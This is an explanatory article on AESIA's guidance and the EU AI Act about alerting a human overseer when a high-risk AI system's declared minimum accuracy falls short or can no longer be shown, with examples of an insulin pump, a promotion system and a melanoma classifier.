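# Alerting a Human When an AI System's Minimum Accuracy Cannot Be Guaranteed

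## What does it mean for a system to call a human when its accuracy falls short?

AI systems that sort complaints, rank employees for promotion or propose doses of medicine all make mistakes, and the companies that sell them usually state how accurate they are. As a further safeguard, a system can alert a person when its stated accuracy no longer holds, or when nobody can show that it holds. That person then checks the system's work or takes over from it. Spain's Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, AESIA (2025), recommends this safeguard in Guide 9, its guide to accuracy. Under the guide, a company that cannot guarantee the minimum accuracy metrics it has set should supply mechanisms to notify a human that the system needs their supervision.

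Guide 9 is one of sixteen guides to the EU AI Act, the European Union's artificial intelligence law. According to AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the web page that presents the series, Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence published the guides with AESIA's collaboration. They grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot programme in which companies and authorities worked through the new rules together. Guide 9, dated 10 December 2025, is not binding and gives practical advice for use until European technical standards are ready. AESIA committed to revising it after the approval of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. A company does not break any rule merely by ignoring the guide's recommendation, but the Act itself might still require such an alert.

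The recommendation appears in sections 4.2 and 4.3 and involves several parties. The *provider* develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation or professional that uses it. The *overseer* is the person who supervises the system and acts on its alerts. For an automated insulin pump, these might be the manufacturer, a hospital and a doctor.

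The English translation makes these roles unclear. In its section 4.3, the notification mechanisms go to the "user", a word that could mean the person at the screen. In the Spanish original, AESIA (2025) writes *responsable del despliegue*, the Act's Spanish term for the deployer. So the deploying organisation receives the mechanisms and must have internal processes for acting on them. AESIA divides the work the same way in the Spanish text of Guide 6, on human oversight, where the provider supplies the oversight measures and the deployer puts them into practice.

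"Accuracy" here means both accuracy in the narrow sense and performance in general, according to a note in the Spanish text on the word *precisión*. The right measure depends on the task. For a system that separates true complaints from false ones, AESIA's example uses the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a system that cannot tell them apart and 1 for a perfect one. For a system that ranks employees, it uses a score for the quality of the ranking. These measures generally require *labels*, the correct answers against which someone checks the outputs. The *accuracy floor* is the minimum value that the provider states and commits to maintaining.

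### When accuracy cannot be guaranteed

AESIA does not define "cannot be guaranteed". The clearest case is a measured fall, such as when the provider promised 98% accuracy and the system scored 97% on the latest test. The phrase also covers cases where the evidence behind the guarantee is no longer valid, even if the system works exactly as before.

Guide 13 (AESIA, 2025), on monitoring a system after its sale, describes a company that uses AI to decide on promotions, and asks how anyone could tell that the system was right not to promote a particular employee. It suggests using a control sample, in which the human resources team evaluates some employees by hand, as it did before the system arrived, and compares its decisions with the system's. The team's decisions serve as labels, but they are human judgements, so the resulting figure measures agreement with the team more than correctness.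 If the company drops the control sample to save time, the system may still be as good as before, but the company will no longer have the labels it needs to check.

The same guide describes the company merging with another firm whose data never entered the system. The old test results cover only the original workforce, so they give little evidence of how well the system ranks the new employees, and the accuracy figure in the instructions may no longer be correct.

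An *accuracy shortfall* occurs when a system's accuracy is below its minimum, or when nobody can any longer show that it is above it. This is an interpretation of AESIA's wording, and a narrower one that covers only measured falls is possible. Guide 9 also describes a dashboard that lets staff act when accuracy leaves its defined working range, and that example needs only measured falls. The broader reading will also produce alerts about systems that are working well.

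Still, under the narrow reading, a provider that stopped collecting labels would never measure a fall in accuracy, and so would never have to alert anyone. The guarantee would then seem to have little value, so the broad reading is probably better.

### One output or many

A *trigger* is the rule that determines which measurements lead to a call for human attention. It can apply to the whole system or to a single output.

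A *system-level trigger* fires when accuracy over many outputs has fallen. In Guide 13's example, the promotion system scores 99.8%, then 99.6%, then 99.2% in successive tests, against a minimum of 98%. A trigger set at the minimum does not fire, even though accuracy is clearly declining. AESIA uses these figures to argue for keeping a history of results. If a fourth test came out at 97.5%, the trigger would fire. That would cast doubt on every recommendation the system makes, but it would not show which employees' cases went wrong.

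A *case-level trigger* fires when the system's confidence in a single output is too low. For the promotion system, AESIA proposes an ensemble, a set of models that each answer the same question and whose combined answers yield a confidence value. A provider could add a rule that a human resources officer decides if the models disagree too much about an employee. Passing the case on in this way is called *deferral*. AESIA does not spell out such a rule in Guide 9, but it recommends that each output ideally come with a measure of uncertainty, and the rule requires little more than that.

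Read strictly, the notification passages in Guide 9 concern the accuracy of the system as a whole. A single output is either right or wrong, so it has no accuracy rate that could fall below a minimum. Individual cases still matter, because deferring the doubtful ones to a human can raise accuracy on those the system keeps, and because high overall accuracy doesn't help a person whose case the system got wrong.

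Case-level triggers depend heavily on *calibration*, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 outputs it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Guide 9 warns that uncalibrated models do not always provide a usable level of certainty with their outputs. A badly calibrated system can give wrong answers with high confidence, and a trigger based on low confidence will miss them.

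This can happen to a system that was well calibrated when it was sold. *Drift* is a change, after deployment, in the inputs or in how inputs relate to correct answers. AESIA (2025) treats the two separately in Guide 10, on robustness. Complaints to the police might start to come from different provinces or use different words, which is a change in the inputs. Or the same words might come to signal a false complaint where they once signalled a true one. In AESIA's example, the provider of the complaint-sorting system designs it on the assumption that drift will occur. Confidence values learned from the old complaints may then be misleading, and only a check over many cases would reveal this.

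### Temporary and persistent shortfalls

Guide 10 also makes this recommendation, but distinguishes temporary variation in the metrics from variation that persists as a degradation of the system's response. In the Spanish text, AESIA asks the provider to make mechanisms available for notifying a human in both cases. Part of that sentence is missing from the English translation.

The metrics in this passage measure robustness. AESIA says that one aim of robustness is to preserve the accuracy a system reached in testing, especially on new inputs. Extending the distinction to accuracy is therefore a small inference, though AESIA does not make it explicitly.

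The two situations call for different responses. When a batch of badly scanned complaints lowers the system's accuracy for an afternoon, officers can read those complaints themselves, and the problem ends with the batch. If complainants have gradually changed how they describe a common crime, reading by hand is only a temporary fix. The provider has to correct the system, perhaps by retraining it on newer complaints. If the provider cannot restore the guaranteed accuracy, AESIA wants it to update the documentation and notify the deployers.

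A temporary variation in accuracy and a persistent one can look identical on the first day. Guide 10 sets no duration after which a variation counts as persistent, and probably no single figure would suit both a police station and an insulin pump. AESIA asks for notification in both cases, so a deployer can send an alert without first deciding which kind it faces, and the overseer can work that out afterwards.

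### From measurement to action

Alerting a human takes several steps, and if any is missing, the others achieve little. Someone or something measures the system, a rule compares the result with a minimum or an expected range, a notification reaches a person with the authority to act, and that person acts.

AESIA's Guide 13 illustrates most of this chain with a fictional smart insulin pump. The pump's software normally makes close to 45 predictions a minute, but one day the number jumps to 3,640. The pump's records travel over a secure connection to a records management system. An alert system then compares the count with a normal range that its designers chose beforehand and detects the anomaly.

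Much depends on that range. In an annex to the same guide, AESIA gives the expected range for the insulin system as 90 to 180 predictions a minute, which would make the usual 45 abnormal. The mismatch is a minor fault, since AESIA cautions that its examples are not specifications for real systems, but it shows how easily a range that suits one installation can produce nonsense in another.

Next, the alert system notifies the supervisors by email, text message or another channel the organisation uses. AESIA recommends using more than one channel and sending periodic messages to confirm that the system is behaving properly. Without these messages, a supervisor who hears nothing cannot tell whether the pump is working properly or the alert system has failed.

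The supervisors then examine the indicators and review the system. In AESIA's sample incident report, they find that the problem affects a single device, which needs an on-site inspection. The report also records when the anomaly began, its effect, and how the pump was configured at the time.

The example leaves open who protects the patient in the meantime. Guide 13 deals mainly with the provider's own monitoring, and its supervisors are primarily investigators. The human in Guide 9 is someone the deployer's processes must reach. AESIA partly addresses the question for the pump in Guide 6. Medical and technical staff together handle alerts from the system or the patient, and a doctor validates or adjusts each proposed dose before the patient takes it. An email to a technician does not affect the next dose unless the technician can stop the pump or reach the doctor.

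The overseer therefore needs authority as well as skill. Recital 73 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, calls for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer who knows the system has gone wrong but needs a manager's permission to set its output aside is a weak safeguard at night, when the manager may be unreachable.

An alert is useful even if a doctor already approves every dose. One reason is that the doctor can't review every prediction. Forty-five predictions a minute come to nearly 65,000 a day, so the descriptions in the two guides are consistent only if most predictions never become a proposed dose. An alert also changes what the doctor should do with the doses that are proposed. A doctor who has seen hundreds of sensible doses may reasonably give the next one a quick look, but an alert is a reason to work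 out the dose independently or stop using the system. Guide 6 calls for a means of immediate deactivation whatever the level of human involvement, and Guide 10 provides for automatic shutdown if nobody responds within a safe time.

A more basic limit of the pump example is that the number of predictions a minute does not measure accuracy. All 3,640 predictions could be correct. The pump could also make its usual 45 predictions a minute, get every one wrong, and raise no alert from this indicator. The count is a stand-in that is easy to observe and may change when something is wrong. AESIA treats an unusually high count as a hint of possible unreported errors in the system.

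The jump is relevant to the supervisors because the pump is now running in a way that nobody expected, and its past test results may no longer apply. The jump is therefore a possible shortfall of the second kind, a loss of evidence, even though no one has observed a wrong dose.

Labels tend to arrive late, which gives providers a practical reason to rely on stand-ins for accuracy. The company with the promotion system has to wait to see how the promoted employee performs, and the effect of a dose of insulin shows in the patient's blood sugar only after the injection. In its list of indicators for Guide 13, AESIA notes that error rate, accuracy and two related measures in many cases can't be obtained in real time, so they belong in periodic evaluations rather than continuous monitoring. An alert that arrives within minutes will therefore often be based on something other than accuracy.

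## Does the law require such an alert?

No article of the EU AI Act expressly requires a system to alert a human when its accuracy falls below a given level. The Act does require providers to declare their systems' accuracy, and it requires both providers and deployers to monitor the systems' performance and act when something goes wrong. Whether these requirements imply a duty to supply an alert depends mainly on how one reads Article 14, on human oversight.

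These duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use. Employment is on the list, so AESIA's promotion system qualifies. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. The insulin pump is in this group. An online shop's product recommendations are normally in neither group, so these articles don't require anyone to oversee their accuracy.

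### What the provider must supply

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not define "appropriate", and it contains nothing about alerts.

The word "consistently" still gives the declared figure some force after the sale. If a provider declares 98% and the system later scores 97% in one test, the difference may be chance, and few people would call the system inconsistent. If accuracy falls to 90% and stays there, the provider will struggle to argue that the system performs as declared. But a provider can apparently comply with the duty to declare by stating that the system scored 98% in testing, without promising any minimum. AESIA's recommendation assumes that the provider has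 committed to a minimum accuracy, which the article does not require.

In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the level of accuracy that the deployer can expect and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs. For the promotion system, they should probably warn that the rankings may be less accurate for employees who differ from those in the test data. Article 13 does not require the system to repeat that warning if the company then merges with another firm, so somebody in human resources has to remember it and realise that it now applies.

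Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it automatically records events over its lifetime. These logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system's operation. An alert can use the logs, but an entry protects people only if someone reads it. A log of the pump's activity would show a jump in the number of predictions immediately, but it would show a fall in accuracy only once the correct answers had arrived.

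Article 14 comes closest to requiring an alert. The amended text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build an oversight measure into the system when technically feasible, identify a measure for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The pump's manufacturer could build in an alarm, for example, or tell the hospital to set one up on its own records system. Either way, the manufacturer must identify the measure before it sells the pump.

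Under paragraph 4, overseers must be able to monitor the system well enough to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" (point (a)). A measured fall below the declared accuracy would normally count as unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to set the system aside, or to disregard, override or reverse an output (point (d)), and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (point (e)).

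The powers in points (d) and (e) are useful only to someone who already suspects a problem. A doctor can override a dose at any time, but has no reason to override one that looks normal. Point (a) covers detecting the problem. It makes the overseer responsible for detection and requires the provider to make detection possible. The text leaves open whether the provider must send a message or only make the figures available to someone who looks for them.

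Recital 73 goes a little further by treating as essential, "as appropriate", mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer's decisions about "if, when and how to intervene", or about stopping a system that does not perform as intended. Informing people *when* to intervene is hard without some kind of signal, so the recital is the best textual support for an alert. That support is weak because recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but do not create duties of their own. A provider could also argue that a clear dashboard informs the overseer well enough.

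### What must happen during use

Once the system is running, the deployer does much of the daily work. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the instructions when using and monitoring the system.

The deployer's duties therefore depend heavily on the provider's instructions. If the pump's instructions tell the hospital to set up an alarm and send it to the doctor on duty, the hospital has to do so. If they only suggest looking at the figures every three months, a hospital that does this has a good argument that it has met its monitoring duty. The article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's oversight measures. This lets the hospital decide which doctor gets the alarm, but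 probably does not allow it to leave the alarm switched off.

Article 26 separately requires a deployer, to the extent that it controls the input data, to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. For example, a company that merges with another firm and starts feeding the new employees' records into its promotion system should ask whether those records suit the system. The company might then discover that it no longer has enough evidence of the system's accuracy, months before any test could reveal a fall in accuracy.

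The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months could be too short for checking accuracy. If a company judges a promotion by how the employee performs over the following year, it needs to compare the system's original ranking with that later assessment. If it deletes its logs after six months, it may no longer have the ranking.

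Article 72 also requires the provider to have a post-market monitoring system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the definition of such a system, which covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Under the 2024 wording of Article 72, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies.

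This limits the loophole there would be if only a measured fall in accuracy counted as a shortfall. Under Article 72, a provider that stopped collecting any usable evidence of performance would probably breach the Act, even if the system was working perfectly. But the provider depends on others for much of this evidence. In the promotion example, the company's human resources team makes the manual assessments, and the provider sees them only if the company shares them.

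Article 72 ensures that the provider's staff eventually learn about a decline, but not that the overseer learns in time. The doctor who is about to approve a dose may work for another organisation and hear nothing until the provider has finished its analysis.

### What must happen when something has gone wrong

The Act requires some notifications, but organisations send them to each other. Under Article 20 as adopted, a provider that has reason to consider that its system does not comply with the Act must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. A persistent drop well below the declared accuracy could trigger these duties, because the system would arguably no longer meet Article 15.

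A deployer has a matching duty under Article 26. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may result in a "risk" as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market, and suspend use of the system. The definition comes from EU product safety law and roughly covers dangers to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A pump that proposes wrong doses would easily meet this test, but a promotion system that scores 97% when its provider declared 98% probably would not, unless the extra mistakes fell mainly on one group of employees.

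Both duties begin with a "reason to consider", so neither organisation can wait for proof. They apply more clearly to a bad test result, which is a reason to think that something is wrong, than to a lapse in the evidence. When a company drops its control sample, for example, it only loses a reason to think that everything is right. That company probably doesn't have to suspend the system under Article 26. The stronger legal objection is that its monitoring has failed.

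Article 73 applies later still. It requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authorities, in general no more than 15 days after becoming aware of them, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. Osborne Clarke's copy of the definitions lists what counts as serious:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
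- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A fall in accuracy is reportable only when it leads to one of the results on this list. For medical devices, Article 73 as adopted covers only the fundamental rights cases, because the medical device rules have their own system for reporting injuries. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. These reports are made after the harm, so they may protect later patients but not the one who received the wrong dose.

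Together, the articles require someone to look for declining performance and someone to respond to it, but they do not specify how the overseer should be told when a decline is measured.

### Strict and lenient readings of Article 14

On a strict reading, Article 14 requires an alert wherever people could not oversee the system effectively without one. On a lenient reading, the provider only has to supply a means of checking, such as a dashboard or a periodic review, and an alert is optional.

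The argument for the strict reading is that the law requires people to be able to oversee the system *effectively* while it is in use. Suppose a hospital reviews the pump's results every 90 days. At 45 predictions a minute, a fault that begins just after one review could affect about 5.8 million predictions before the next. Few people would call that effective oversight of a device that doses insulin. A live dashboard is better, but only while somebody is watching it, and a hospital is unlikely to pay someone to watch one pump's accuracy figures all night.

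Article 14(4)(b) supports this argument by requiring the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Legislators evidently expected people to trust systems that usually work, and a provider whose only safeguard is an overseer's constant checking has not taken that expectation seriously.

The wording of the Act supports the lenient reading. When legislators wanted a particular mechanism, they specified it. They required automatic logs, named the stop button, and required two people to verify each match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. They did not specify an alert. The abilities in paragraph 4 also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers room to choose simpler measures.

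There is also a practical argument for leniency. The correct answers needed to measure accuracy often arrive late, so the provider may have no current accuracy figure to base an alert on. Article 14 requires built-in measures only when they are technically feasible, so it can hardly require a real-time accuracy alarm from a provider that doesn't have those answers in real time.

These are good arguments against requiring an alert in every system, but the strict reading does not require that. If a company runs its promotion system once a year and human resources checks a control sample before announcing the results, the check comes before anyone loses a promotion. An alert would add little, and the review satisfies both readings. The readings differ for systems like the pump, where harm can occur before the next scheduled check. There, the lenient reading would allow a provider to comply by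 supplying a tool that nobody could use in time. That is hard to reconcile with Article 14(2), which requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks. The strict reading is therefore probably better, at least for systems that can do serious harm quickly.

Even the strict reading requires less than AESIA recommends. A provider could satisfy it with an alarm for strange inputs or an unusual number of predictions, without setting an accuracy floor or tying the alarm to one. Point (a) of Article 14(4) covers anomalies of every kind, so the lack of real-time labels is less of an obstacle than it first appears. But the strict reading offers little protection when a system behaves normally while the evidence for its accuracy goes out of date.

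No court has had to choose between these readings, because Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk, but not what effective oversight consists of. The Commission plans further guidelines to help companies comply, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and these could address the question.

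A cautious provider might reduce Article 14 of the EU AI Act to a checklist of a dashboard, a stop button and a training manual. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that such checklists may fall short of the Act's broader goal of reducing risk. A provider could tick every item without finding out whether a doctor would notice a failing pump.

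### When the duties begin

The requirements for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The EU postponed both, a few days before the earlier date, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set fixed new dates:

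| Kind of system | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the uses in Annex III | The promotion system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products regulated under Annex I | The insulin pump | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly meant to give businesses time to understand and implement technical standards, many of which are still being developed. Until these dates, a provider that ignores Article 14 or 15 does not break the AI Act, although other laws, such as those on medical devices, may already impose similar duties.

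White & Case adds that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 12 to 15, 20 and 26. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, are in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not seem to cover them. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because Article 72 requires providers to check whether their systems comply with requirements in Chapter III, and there is little to check before those requirements apply. Chapter III also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

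Some systems have longer to comply. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), a chart by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives August 2030 as the last date for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. This extra time is for systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply. Private companies' existing systems generally stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using an old promotion system for years without any duty under Article 14, even though old systems are the most likely to have drifted from their test results.

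For products, the duties themselves may also change. Under a new provision in Osborne Clarke's copy, the Commission can limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law already gives equal or better protection. It must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. The medical device rules might then govern the pump's alarms, and part of Article 14 might no longer apply to its manufacturer. The provision forbids any limit that would reduce the overall level of protection.

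### The draft standard on human oversight

Technical standards should eventually turn Article 14's general wording into requirements specific enough for engineers to implement. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them in a joint committee at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but if the Commission accepts one and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Other providers have to demonstrate compliance another way.

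The draft European standard (prEN) that matters most here is prEN 18229-3:2026, on human oversight. According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a consultation page from the British standards body BSI, it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. These are mainly providers. The German standards body DIN sells the full text from about 105 euros and shows the table of contents for free on its page *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The headings show which topics the draft covers, but not what it requires.

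Alerts have their own clause, 5.3.3, "Alert-triggered intervention measures", which takes up about one page of a roughly thirty-page document. The clauses on either side deal with retrospective review and continuous monitoring. Presumably, retrospective review means examining outputs afterwards, as when a company checks a sample of last year's promotions, and continuous monitoring means a person watches the system as it runs. With an alert, the person can do other work until a signal arrives.

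An earlier clause of the draft, on risk management, covers identifying risk scenarios, then the "reaction timeframe", then selecting and documenting measures. This order suggests that a provider should work out what could go wrong and how quickly somebody would have to react before choosing the kind of oversight. That would point towards an alert or constant monitoring for the pump, where a wrong dose can do harm within hours, while a retrospective review might be enough for yearly promotions. The strict reading of Article 14 leads to much the same result. However, it is unclear from the headings whether the draft obliges a provider to choose an alert in the pump's case or only regulates the alerts that providers decide to use.

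Other headings show that the committee has considered how alerts fail. One clause deals with "overload and conflict", which probably includes overseers who receive more alerts than they can handle. Two others deal with cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible and with testing for automation bias. Another covers specifications for notifications that the deployer implements. In the pump example, the manufacturer might have to specify what the hospital's alarm must report and who should receive it, which would fit the division of labour in AESIA's guides.

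None of the headings mentions accuracy. The committee has moved that subject to a different document, and the change makes AESIA's references out of date. In Guide 6, AESIA refers readers to prEN 18229-1 as the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. That was still right in February 2026, when ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation, described a two-part framework with accuracy and robustness in Part 2. By July, the committee had split up the old Part 1, as a list in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official quality portal, makes clear. There are now five parts:

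| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| 18229-1 | Logging |
| 18229-2 | Transparency |
| 18229-3 | Human oversight |
| 18229-4 | Accuracy |
| 18229-5 | Robustness |

A provider that follows AESIA's reference today will therefore find a draft about logging. For accuracy, it needs Part 4, which DIN lists as a project that began on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on a website that tracks standards, lists Part 4's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy in any sector. The committee can build on a joint text on accuracy and robustness that it had already prepared by early 2026. Part 4 is still behind Part 3, though, so providers may get a standard on how to alert an overseer before they get one on accuracy.

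Part 3 is still a draft. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments from the German public until 7 October. This was part of the enquiry, the stage in which national standards bodies across Europe comment and vote on a draft. As of early December 2026, no result appears to be public. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes new procedures under which a committee confirms the next step within six weeks of an enquiry, and a draft that passes normally goes straight to publication. CEN is introducing them in phases from the last quarter of 2026, so they may not apply to this draft.

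A negative vote would delay the standard but probably not stop it. ETUC reported that the same committee's draft on quality management received 1,288 comments and failed its enquiry in January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité was listing it as a published standard. If the oversight draft followed a similar path, it could still be published well before December 2027.

Outsiders have had little chance to influence any of this before the enquiry stage, because the committee's drafts are confidential while it works on them. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for alerts because the choice between the strict and the lenient reading may in practice depend on the wording of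 a clause like 5.3.3, and most hospitals and employees will never see the discussions behind that wording.

### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's high-risk category and includes uses in health care and hiring. Businesses that provide high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, measures to protect users, and people to manage and supervise the system. As enacted, the law does not mention an alert for falling accuracy, and it has no equivalent of the EU's duty to declare an accuracy level. It is less detailed than the EU's law and leaves much of the detail to a decree and government guidance.

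The US federal rules for high-impact AI are narrower, because they bind only federal agencies in their own use of AI. They come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them and to monitor them afterwards, partly through periodic human review. Where possible, the monitoring should be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the context of its use. This comes close to covering cases where the evidence of a system's accuracy no longer holds, as well as cases where measured accuracy has fallen, because a change of context can make old test results unreliable before anyone has observed an error.

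Agencies must also ensure suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. An agency must stop using any system that does not meet these minimum practices and has no waiver. The memorandum does not require the system to alert anyone. An agency could comply through scheduled reviews alone if they amount to suitable oversight for the system, though they probably would not for something as fast as an insulin pump.

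## How is the minimum set, and when has a system fallen below it?

To set an accuracy floor, a provider has to choose a measure of accuracy, the lowest value it will accept, and a test of whether the system still reaches that value. The EU AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the provider makes most of these decisions itself. Those decisions determine which failures lead to an alert.

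In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of all outputs that are correct. The European Commission uses the word more broadly, for a system's ability to do the task it was designed for. Schnurr (2025) points out in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* that this broader meaning can include speed, for example in a connected car, where a late answer can cause harm.

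### How a poor system can score 98%

Suppose a system examines photographs of 1,000 moles, 20 of which are melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer.

| | System flags it | System clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Harmless mole | 5 | 975 | 980 |

The system classifies 980 of the 1,000 moles correctly, so its accuracy is 98%, but it misses 15 of the 20 melanomas. A program that labeled every mole benign would also be 98% accurate.

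*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) mentions a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate, and notes that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system that never reported it could score about as well. In Guide 9, AESIA advises providers to compare their systems with trivial ones like this, but not only with those.

Other measures reveal the failure. *Recall* is the share of real melanomas that the system finds, here 25%. *Precision* is the share of flagged moles that are melanomas, here 50%. AESIA's sample indicators in Guide 13 include an acceptable range for recall that starts at 80%. This system would fail a recall floor set at that level, even though it would pass a 98% floor on accuracy.

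Providers also need to define the measure by a formula, because the same name can refer to different measures. Guide 13 gives an example of a promotion system with "96% accuracy", which AESIA explains as being right about 96 of every 100 employees it recommended for promotion. That is precision, and AESIA warns that the figure ignores mistakes about employees who were not recommended. The confusion probably comes from the Spanish text, which uses *precisión*, the Act's Spanish word for accuracy and also the usual Spanish word for precision.

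Even a single measure can have two conflicting minimums. AESIA's sample indicators set the maximum error rate at 10% but the minimum accuracy at 85%, which is an error rate of 15%. A system with 87% accuracy would therefore pass the accuracy check but fail the error-rate check.

### Four choices behind the number

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices in any evaluation of performance: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result to accept. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each technical decision also involves a judgement about which harms are acceptable.

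The choice of metrics determines how much each kind of error counts. Plain accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a needless referral as equally bad, although the first can be fatal and the second usually causes some worry and takes up an appointment. A provider could count each missed melanoma as, say, 50 needless referrals. Some philosophers object that no such number exists, because a death and the efficiency of a health service cannot be measured on one scale. This objection is serious, but it also applies to plain accuracy, which sets the number at one.

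A provider that uses several metrics has to decide how to balance them. It can merge precision and recall into a single figure, the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The system in the table has an F1 score of 0.33. A system with 25% precision and 50% recall has the same score, yet it finds ten melanomas where the other finds five. A provider can avoid hiding this difference by setting a separate floor for each metric, but as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, someone still has to decide how high each floor should be. Separate floors are probably better for an alert anyway, because the overseer learns which kind of error has increased.

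Choosing how to measure accuracy mostly means choosing the test cases. They have to resemble the cases the system will handle in use, including difficult ones and, for melanoma, photographs from different devices. If the test contains several photographs of the same patient, the provider should usually keep all of that patient's photographs out of the training data. Otherwise the result is a less reliable guide to how the system will perform on new patients.

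The last choice is how high to set the minimum. An obvious standard is how well people do the same task, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether that means the average person or the best one. The minimum also depends on the system's role. They argue that a system that replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist has to do better than dermatologists, while a lower level may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

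Schnurr proposes a more definite rule, that the floor should be the average accuracy of humans at the task, or that of an established technical system if one is commonly used and is more accurate. Other AI systems count toward the floor only once their accuracy has become normal in the field, so that one exceptional product does not make all its competitors illegal. A provider could go below the floor if it proved that the system's other benefits outweighed the added risk. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank, and companies including Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.

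Schnurr rejects the argument that an AI system's extra risks, such as opaque reasoning, mean it should have to outperform humans. This is partly because risks and benefits of such different kinds do not simply cancel out, and partly because the Act refers to the state of the art, not to an improvement on it.

The human standard is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't work when the labels are the humans' own decisions. In the promotion example, the human resources team is right 100% of the time by definition, so no system could do better. The company would instead have to measure how often two officers, working separately, reach the same decision about the same employee. If they agree only 90% of the time, it makes little sense to require a system to agree with one of them 98% of the time.

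None of this sets a numerical value for "appropriate" accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that a uniform threshold cannot work for uses as different as those the Act covers, and they expect the European standards to prescribe procedures and leave the hard judgements to providers. But the Act requires providers to list their metrics in the technical documentation and explain why those metrics suit the system, so an authority that doubts a minimum can at least examine the reasons for it.

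### Separate floors for groups of people

A single minimum for overall accuracy can hide a system that works badly for a minority. Suppose 90% of employees belong to one group, for which the system is right 99% of the time, and 10% belong to another, for which it is right 89% of the time. Overall accuracy is 98%, so an alert that triggers below 98% would not fire, even though the system makes errors eleven times as often for the smaller group.

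The Act's Annex IV requires the technical documentation to state the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used, but does not require a minimum for each group. AESIA goes further in its complaint-sorting example, where the provider decides that accuracy must not depend on a complainant's address or on whether they belong to a minority.

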